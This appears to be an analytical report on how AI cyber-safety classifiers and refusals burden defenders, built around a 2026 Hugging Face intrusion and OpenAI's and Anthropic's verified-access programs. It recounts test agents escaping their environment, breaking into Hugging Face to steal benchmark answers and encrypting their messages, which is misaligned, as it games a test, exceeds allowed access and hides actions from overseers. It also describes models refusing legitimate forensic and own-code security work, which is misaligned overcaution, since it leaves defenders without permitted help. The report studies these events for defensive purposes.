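Anthropic reported that the bypass had given attackers almost nothing. It said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and that the work involved was routine defence. The tighter classifier therefore gave ordinary users more false positives and improved security very little. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, so its account deserves some caution. But its best public model was off the market, so it may have had little choice about tightening the classifier, regardless of the security gain.

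Classifiers can also become less strict. In a later post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic says it updated the classifier to trigger on many fewer benign biology requests than it did at launch. It's less clear whether a similar update could help defenders as much, because many legitimate security requests look exactly like an attacker's, whereas harmless biology questions usually look harmless.

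### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has also rerouted flagged requests to an older model. It temporarily cuts off customers who trigger its checks too often, so false positives can add up until a legitimate customer loses access.

Suppose OpenAI's monitors had the error rates in the invented example. A security team that sent 5,000 legitimate requests in a month would get about 50 flags, while an attacker who sent 10 malicious requests would get 9 or 10. A system that only counted flags would rank the security team as more suspicious. OpenAI could avoid this by weighing the severity of the flags or the share of requests flagged, but a team that works on attacks all day would probably still stand out.

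### When a block points to a real flaw

Blocks may occasionally be useful to defenders. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, introduces a technique called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. CrowdStrike suggests that when guardrails meant to keep a model from helping attackers block a request, the block can signal a problem that defenders can interpret and act on.

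This is plausible given how such classifiers work. If an agent reviews a thousand files without trouble and the safeguards stop it on one, the model may have been working out how to exploit something in that file. A probe that reads the model's activations could in principle trigger before the model has written anything about the flaw.

A block would usually be weak evidence that a file contains a serious flaw, for the same reason that most blocks in the invented example are mistakes. Suppose that 1 file in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that the safeguards stop the model on 95 percent of those files and 1 percent of the others. A file that triggers a block then has about a 9 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. That is still 87 times the chance for a file picked at random, so a defender with limited time would benefit from reading the blocked files first, as would an attacker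 with a copy of the code.

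## What refusals cost during an intrusion

A wrongly blocked request during routine work delays and annoys an administrator. During an intrusion, the attacker can use that delay to steal another credential or reach another server. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when commercial models blocked much of the company's attempt to work out what the intruder had done.

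### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI researchers had set about 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a large benchmark built from real software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face did not know any of this when it began to investigate.

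Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Responders had to put these in order, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

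Much of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages, scrambled them with a key and compressed them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that responders could find after reproducing the key. The agents also left behind test code that looked just like real malware. Rob T. Lee of the training organization SANS says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because responders couldn't tell the test code from real malware.

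Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse the logs, and first ran them on leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the agents' requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Anthropic intends to allow log analysis, but its classifiers also scan the logs, and logs of an intrusion contain many attacks. In the student competition, models refused none of the log analysis requests, perhaps because few contained live attack code.

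Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face says its agents did in hours what would usually take days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a passage from the company's later report, which adds that GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the scrambled messages. Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, made between 9 and 13 July. The intruder had read five datasets of test solutions, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

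### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face's first disclosure didn't name the models that had refused. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, its second report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also names both models. Since they didn't refuse all of the work, Claude presumably did some of the analysis.

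Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a tighter classifier, less than two weeks before the responders needed the model. The Stack quotes Anthropic's statement from the day before, that a request had to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifier. A log full of stolen credentials and exploit code would not meet that standard.

Cisco Talos says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. That is plausible, since the responders had to try the commercial models, discover the problem and set up a replacement. But Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and Talos gives no figure or source for one. The reduction from days to hours compares using AI with the usual way of working, so it measures how much time GLM-5.2 saved rather than how long the refusals delayed the response. It does roughly indicate how much time a company with no replacement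 would have lost.

It's also unclear whether the intruder was still active when the models refused. ChinaTalk reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had read the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, saw no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 after the attack.

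The dates support ChinaTalk's reading. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. That probably left less than a day in which a refusal could have let the agents get further. The refusals more likely slowed the reconstruction of the intrusion. That delay is still serious, because until responders know what an intruder touched, they can't be sure which credentials to replace or whether the intruder has left another way in.

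Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that defenders should have a model of their own ready before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US*. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its more moderate official position is easier to trust.

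### Whether refusals favour attackers

Hugging Face called its experience an "asymmetry problem" because no usage policy bound the attacker, while guardrails blocked the company's own forensic work. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told CNA that safety rules put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage if the rules restrict them while attackers can still get capable models.

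Cisco Talos calls the burden that refusals place on defenders the "safety penalty". When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which takes time that responders don't have. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing an open-weight model that seldom refuses, or by removing the safety training from one that refuses more often.

Tests by government institutes support the claim that open-weight models do little to resist hacking requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks but complied when asked again a few times. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting.

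The Hugging Face case supports the claim that refusals can get in a defender's way, but not the claim that criminals have an equally good model without limits. The intruding agents ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI prototype, and they refused less because OpenAI had arranged it for a test. No outsider could have rented or downloaded that combination.

Hosted models also stop some attackers. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 and the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied would have had little reason to risk using Claude Code if open-weight models had served them just as well. Talos reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after AI companies banned them, and treats this as a sign that the bans achieve little. But the move must have made their work harder, since they had to find hardware and probably accept a weaker model. Nobody knows how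 many less capable attackers gave up after a refusal, because they leave no intrusion to study.

The most measurable part of the dispute is how much weaker that model would be. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with hosted models on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, and on a series of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. AISI gives detailed results for one of these networks, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

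| Open-weight model | Comparable hosted model on short tasks | Comparable hosted model on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also contain no defenders who might notice the attack.

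Open-weight models could fall further behind again. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Attackers who have to use open-weight models are therefore at a disadvantage too, because those models are less capable rather than because they refuse.

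Whether this justifies a refusal depends on the task. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded to the incident by writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He seems to be right about reading an attacker's log. GLM-5.2 could do it, and attackers hardly need help understanding their own attack, so blocking this work on Claude protected very little. His argument is much weaker for developing new exploits, because the best hosted models are still well ahead there.

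Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) concludes more broadly that open models make cyber defence easier and so make everyone safer. The incident is good evidence that they make defence easier, but it doesn't follow that everyone is safer, because attackers can download the same models.

Attackers and defenders can both use GLM-5.2, so the attacker's advantage comes partly from preparation. An attacker picks a model beforehand and can replace it if it refuses. A defender who hasn't tested a model on attack data may first learn that it refuses during an incident. Most companies would also find it harder than Hugging Face did to get a large model running quickly.

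The lag is also a reason to fix wrongful refusals. AISI describes it as a short period in which defenders with the best hosted models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders can't make much use of that period if the best models refuse their requests. So the evidence supports keeping the strongest offensive help away from unknown users, but it gives no reason to block a company from studying an attack on its own servers.

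### Why automated defence agents suffer more

In Hugging Face's response, a language model in its detection system separated real security alerts from everyday noise, and AI agents later analysed the attacker's log. Refusals do more damage in automated work like this than in a conversation with a person.

A person who gets a refusal can see it and try something else. They might describe the malicious code in words instead of pasting it, ask a narrower question, or switch to another model. Rewording often seems to work, judging by the student data.

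An automated agent typically sends the same instruction with each new piece of evidence. Rewording the instruction may not help if the evidence is what triggers the classifier, and the agent can't leave out the malicious code it has to analyse. A developer could program the agent to keep trying different wordings, but to the provider this might look like a customer repeatedly trying to get attack code past its safeguards. Delangue told Forlini that companies can't risk having their accounts flagged during an active incident.

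The agent may also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic marks a blocked request only with a label on an otherwise normal response, so a program that doesn't check the label could record the refusal as a finished result and move on. OpenAI's error codes are harder to miss, but a program designed to skip errors would have the same problem.

Suppose an agent had to summarize the roughly 6,280 clusters into which Hugging Face grouped the intruder's actions, and the model refused 5 percent of them. The summary would be missing about 314 clusters. These probably wouldn't be a random sample, because clusters containing exploits or stolen credentials are the most likely to trigger a refusal. The resulting timeline could look complete but leave out the most important steps of the attack.

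Sorting alerts carries a similar risk. If a model refuses to rate an alert because it contains attack code, and the program treats a missing rating as a low one, the most serious alerts go to the bottom of the list. There is no sign that this happened at Hugging Face. noze reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals, but that nothing combined them or raised their priority as it should have.

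A developer can prevent the silent failures fairly easily by making the program stop or alert a person whenever a model refuses. Cisco Talos also recommends that companies measure how often their models refuse. An overall rate could be misleading, since an agent that handles thousands of harmless log lines but refuses to handle the one exploit would have a refusal rate close to zero. A list of the refused items would be more useful.

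### Fallback models and their costs

A company that gets refusals during an intrusion could ask the provider for an exception, but it might not get one in time. In his SANS post, Lee says companies should treat a tested model as their fallback, rather than an exception process. He helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review for security executives. The post-mortem lists the AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline among the measures that worked.

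The most independent option is self-hosting, or running an open-weight model on the company's own machines, as Hugging Face did. No provider can then block a request or see the data. The main obstacle is model size. Lorbus's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* describes a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores the model's 753 billion parameters less precisely, shrinking it from about 1.37 terabytes to 459 gigabytes. It then fits on one server with eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). Hugging Face used a similar version made by Nvidia.

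Cisco Talos warns that buying GPUs can take months, that the initial cost is high, and that most security teams have nobody who knows how to run such a system. The computing is cheap by comparison. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 costs about $46 per 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If each of the 17,600 actions took 5,000 tokens to analyse, one pass through the log would cost about $40 at GLM-5.2's price. Responders would go over the material many times, but 50 passes would still cost about $2,000.

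Self-hosting also means trusting whoever made the model. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. But he points out that a US ban on these models would have left Hugging Face with the American ones that had refused. Running a model on an isolated machine would stop it from sending data out, but a backdoor could still make its analysis wrong, so responders would need to check important findings by hand.

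Companies that can't buy the hardware can rent it. Services such as Together AI and Amazon Bedrock let customers run a model of their choice on machines the service manages, without adding refusals of their own. Talos cautions that machines reserved for a single customer are often in short supply. Shared machines are easier to get, but may bring back the filters the customer was trying to avoid. The attack data, with any credentials in it, also leaves the company. For a small company that prepares, renting is still probably the most realistic choice, since it avoids the purchase and most of the maintenance.

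A company can also keep using a commercial model for most work and have a program called a gateway pass refused requests to a smaller model that the company controls. Talos says this guarantees a response with little initial investment, but the response may be poor because the hardest material would go to the weaker model. The gateway also has to detect refusals, which is easy when the model returns an error code and much harder when it gives a vague answer. The commercial provider has already received the data by the time the gateway reroutes a request.

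A team can also plan to split the work between commercial and local models. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends choosing between them according to the job. She teaches a course on local models for forensic work, so she has some interest in promoting them, but she doesn't advise giving up commercial ones. A team could, for example, process raw attack data with a local model and use a commercial model to help write the fixes. This avoids many refusals, but someone has to decide beforehand which data goes to which model.

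The most speculative idea from Talos is a model shared by a whole industry. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have groups that exchange information about threats, and such a group could pay for a model that its members run together. Sharing the cost would give smaller members a model they couldn't afford alone. The members would have to agree on what the model may do and who may use it. They would also have to pay for far more capacity than they normally need, because during an attack on the whole sector they would all use the model at once.

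## OpenAI's verified access program

A company that wants to keep using hosted models during an intrusion can ask the provider in advance for looser limits. OpenAI takes such requests from individuals, companies and governments. It checks who the applicant is and what work they do, decides which models should refuse them less, and monitors how they use those models. The program is less than a year old, and its name, tiers and entry requirements have already changed.

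### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI was preparing a trusted access program. OpenAI launched it as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published that April, says that advanced capabilities should be widely available to defenders but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Most of the participants it names are large banks and technology companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits through a grant program, and the first recipients included companies that secure open-source software. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model for vetted professionals, to government testers in the United States and Britain.

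In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products that now includes the access program. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes three levels: GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, the same model with Trusted Access for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for red teaming and penetration testing. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the most capable level came with stronger identity checks.

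In August, OpenAI reorganized verified access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue changes how its general models treat a defender, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. In September, OpenAI added $1 billion in credits for defenders, which it still advertises on its *Daybreak* page. The Vanguard USA reports that the credits are for participants who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees admission to the program. It released GPT-6 Cyber in November, first to selected Red customers.

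### Who can apply and what OpenAI checks

OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue. Its help pages set out the following conditions.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Sorting reported flaws, secure code review, malware analysis, writing detection rules, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
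| Who can get it | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Approved business and enterprise organizations |
| Account security | For individuals, Advanced Account Security and a physical security key | Single sign-on for the whole organization or workspace |

When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, it said approved individuals could have either one. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception.

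An individual applying for Blue must have a paid plan, live in a region where OpenAI offers the program, and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as one. An applicant must do all this before starting the identity check. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

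Without the key, anyone who stole a verified defender's password could get the looser limits too, and some of the attackers in the Cisco Talos study appeared to be using compromised business accounts. But a defender who has lost every key and uses a recovery code has to wait 48 hours, and an intrusion could be mostly over by then, so it makes sense to register a spare key beforehand.

Administrators whose employer manages their ChatGPT account can't turn on Advanced Account Security, so the employer has to apply. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the employer fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity verification company, then asks the employer's contact to complete a check on the business. OpenAI makes its own assessment and decides whether the employer qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

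OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended work and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion probably favours well-known researchers and large companies. An administrator who runs six servers at a small firm may have little to say about the wider ecosystem, even though resetting a lost password on one of those servers is legitimate.

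Because account checks can't prove permission for a particular machine, users must also agree to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. This is still a claim of authorization, but OpenAI has identified the person making it and can hold them to it, so it is more credible than the same claim from a stranger in a chat.

### What approval changes

The tier determines which models refuse less. OpenAI's help page gave these rules at the end of November 2026.

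| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
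| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue has become less useful since August, when its main model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released five general models on which Blue alone has no effect, so a defender with Blue has to choose between a model that refuses less and a newer one that refuses as much as it would for any other user.

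OpenAI hasn't explained this choice on its help pages, but the likely reason is that attackers could do more damage with reduced refusals on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

After approval, standard safeguards stay in place until Daybreak is turned on. An organization's owner enables it for particular employees, or for particular projects that use the API, the interface through which programs call a model. In the Codex app, the user then has to switch on Daybreak before making a request. A program calling GPT-6.1 Terra must include a setting that requests reduced refusals, or the model answers under standard safeguards.

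Mistakes in this setup are easy to miss. An automated agent could summarize harmless logs for weeks under standard safeguards, and its owners might not notice until an intrusion produced a log full of attack code. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests testing access with the React exploit request that the company had earlier used to show what verified users can get. The guide warns that a refusal may come from a wrong setting or a policy limit, so an administrator whose test is refused may still not know what to fix.

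### What stays blocked

OpenAI's August announcement says that Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's current help pages warn approved users that separate safety checks may still block, slow or reroute a request, and that the model itself may refuse.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused OpenAI's example request for a tool to decrypt Chrome's cookies even with Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

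A request may also fail because OpenAI's systems classify it as too ambiguous to complete safely. The request from the administrator with the locked server is inherently ambiguous, so it could fail for this reason. OpenAI invites approved users to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards block, but reporting one won't help much during an active intrusion.

Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work. They can't resell it, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. This could exclude some of the people who most need it, because many small companies have no administrator and pay another firm to run their servers. OpenAI allows work on other people's systems with explicit permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". It isn't clear which rule would apply to a firm that runs its clients' servers.

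OpenAI has a separate partner program for companies that protect others. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the program brings its cyber models into security firms' products, services and operations. A small company might therefore benefit from the models through a supplier without applying for access itself.

### Monitoring and data retention

Identity checks can't show what a user will do next, so OpenAI also monitors approved users. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorization, protection against stolen credentials and checks that block high-risk assistance. By default, an organization's programs can reach the model only from approved internet addresses. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request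 involves high-risk behaviour.

OpenAI also encourages Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode called auto-review. When an agent's action requires extra permission, the reviewer evaluates it before it runs and can block it. Even if the model accepts an approved tester's job, the reviewer may therefore stop one of its steps.

These measures conflict with some customers' need for confidentiality. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests and answers. Daybreak approval doesn't include it, so customers have to request it separately. Programs that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally also need a safeguard called Private Safety Processing, which presumably lets OpenAI check for misuse in traffic it doesn't keep.

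Retention matters to incident responders because an intrusion log may contain working credentials and customers' personal data. Hugging Face kept such data in-house by running an open-weight model itself. OpenAI told customers that they could continue to opt out of having their Daybreak use included in model training, according to The Vanguard USA. Opting out limits what OpenAI does with the data but doesn't stop the company from storing it.

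OpenAI has a reasonable case for wanting records, though, because without them it would struggle to catch a verified user who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests.

### What the published completion rates measure

OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, is still the best-documented comparison of refusals. Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2 percent, while GPT-5.6-Cyber reached 95 percent. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, but doesn't state in its announcement how many requests it used or how it chose them.

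The test covers work that OpenAI intends for Red, so Blue's gain of half a percentage point is a poor measure of its usefulness. OpenAI recommends Blue for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, but the announcement gives no completion rates for those. Removing the outside screening probably helps more with these tasks. For instance, Sol might explain an intruder's log that a classifier would have flagged because of the commands in it.

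Another result in the same announcement is hard to reconcile with the 2 percent. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that Anthropic also used, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. It couldn't have done so if it refused nearly all exploit development. OpenAI says that Sol still refuses requests such as penetration testing of systems in live use, so its refusals may depend heavily on the setting. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the completion test from requests that Sol tended to refuse.

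The Red tier doesn't always produce better results, either. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, and OpenAI attributes this to the model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. A team with both tiers might sensibly use Sol for reports and switch to GPT-5.6-Cyber when Sol refuses.

Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* gives GPT-6 Cyber's completion rates as 100 percent for general safety and patching requests, 96 percent for building exploits and 97 percent for authorized red teaming. It doesn't describe the test or give a general model's rates on the same requests. The figures suggest that approved customers will get few refusals, but they don't show how many more an ordinary user would get.

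OpenAI compared the two kinds of model on RemoteExploitBench, the test in which Astra with Blue refused every task. But according to OpenAI's help page, Blue normally leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. If OpenAI ran the test that way, the result shows how Astra responds to users in general, not how much Blue helps on models whose safeguards it does loosen.

### What people have done with the models

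OpenAI's announcements give more space to discoveries than to refusals. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and Google has fixed the one OpenAI describes in detail. With GPT-6 Cyber, they found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that they also built exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of which were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux effort cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each working exploit.

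Accounts differ on how many of these flaws are now fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners of the affected software have patched all of them. Help Net Security says Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat reports that some other fixes were still in progress. The more cautious accounts are easier to believe for a project of this size.

The industrial security company Dragos put a Red model on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions. The model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers when they detect a fault.

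These results show that people use the models for serious defensive work. They are poor evidence about wrongful refusals, since OpenAI's researchers made most of the discoveries and didn't have to apply to their own program. One customer, SpecterOps chief technology officer Jared Atkinson, did comment on refusals. He said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort, and that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. He isn't a typical user, because OpenAI had given his company early access and published his comment in its announcement.

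### Rejections and lost access

According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Without the number of applicants, that figure can't show how hard it is to get in.

Applicants can pass the identity check and still be rejected, because OpenAI also judges their intended work and the risk. Its support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. A detailed explanation would teach attackers how to pass, but without one, an honest applicant can't correct a misunderstanding. OpenAI could probably tell people whether the problem was their identity, their region or their proposed work without helping attackers much.

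Approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI acknowledges that it corrected a technical error in its verification process and then removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized and invited those users to reapply, but did not guarantee that it would restore their access. Responders who plan to rely on Blue in an emergency therefore have a good reason to keep a fallback model.

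### Whether Blue leaves defenders behind attackers

Security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI partly addresses this complaint in its help pages, where it says that it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue and that Blue users can choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

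The strength of the complaint depends on the researcher's work. Someone reconstructing an intrusion can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, and that model is probably stronger than any the attacker can download. Blue also officially covers checking patches, so it should help with many proofs of concept.

An independent researcher who tests live websites for bug bounties is much worse off. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol refuses penetration testing of production systems even with Blue, and individuals can't apply for Red. A criminal attacking the same websites can use an open-weight model that seldom refuses. The researcher can too, but then gains nothing from having passed OpenAI's checks.

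## Anthropic's verified access program

Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers instead of a single level of access. All three include the same models but differ in how much security work Anthropic's safeguards allow. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves separately trained models for its higher tier.

### Project Glasswing and the original program

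Anthropic first shared its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They used the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

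The original Cyber Verification Program followed later that month. It was free and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Approval unlocked high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited uses. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a customer, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the unlocked activities. Command-and-control infrastructure remained prohibited, although red teams often need it to imitate a real intruder.

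Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why the company was slow to offer Mythos more widely. Attackers can try to steer a model if they have direct access to it, but not if they receive only a finished patch or alert. In August, Anthropic therefore added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a code scanner for Enterprise customers, before opening direct access to more defenders.

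Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the figures come from 33 reports covering only some partners, so the real total is probably higher. A vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

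The October revision merged Glasswing with the verification program. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier.

### What Claude blocks without approval

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use these models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. In the October version of its help page, Anthropic also lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, but warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation.

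The safeguards often interrupt work on source code too. They interrupted about half of the analysis requests that Saebo and colleagues sent to Opus 5.5. The classifiers usually can't identify who owns the code, so they are likely to block owners' requests too.

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, then stopped and referred him to the verification program. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union. A week earlier, Anthropic had put into effect a new version of its Usage Policy, which says that its restrictions don't prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. The developer was doing work that Anthropic says needs no approval, though this is only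 one case and he didn't identify the Claude model.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, a less restrictive version of its most capable public model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing produced about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Requests for penetration testing and exploit generation still go to Opus 4.8. The 60 percent figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

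### The three tiers

The table gives the rules that Anthropic had published by the start of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure as a test, research into the most severe techniques |
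| Eligible applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| User limits | No default limit for organizations; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business details, description of the work | The same, plus proof of professional testing, such as certifications or accreditation | Authorization to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
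| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Some forms, such as codes sent by text message, still fail if the user types the code into a fake login page. Phishing-resistant forms, such as physical security keys, prevent this. An API key is a credential that lets a program call the model, so a thief who copied one from an approved company could use the model under the looser limits without stealing anyone's password.

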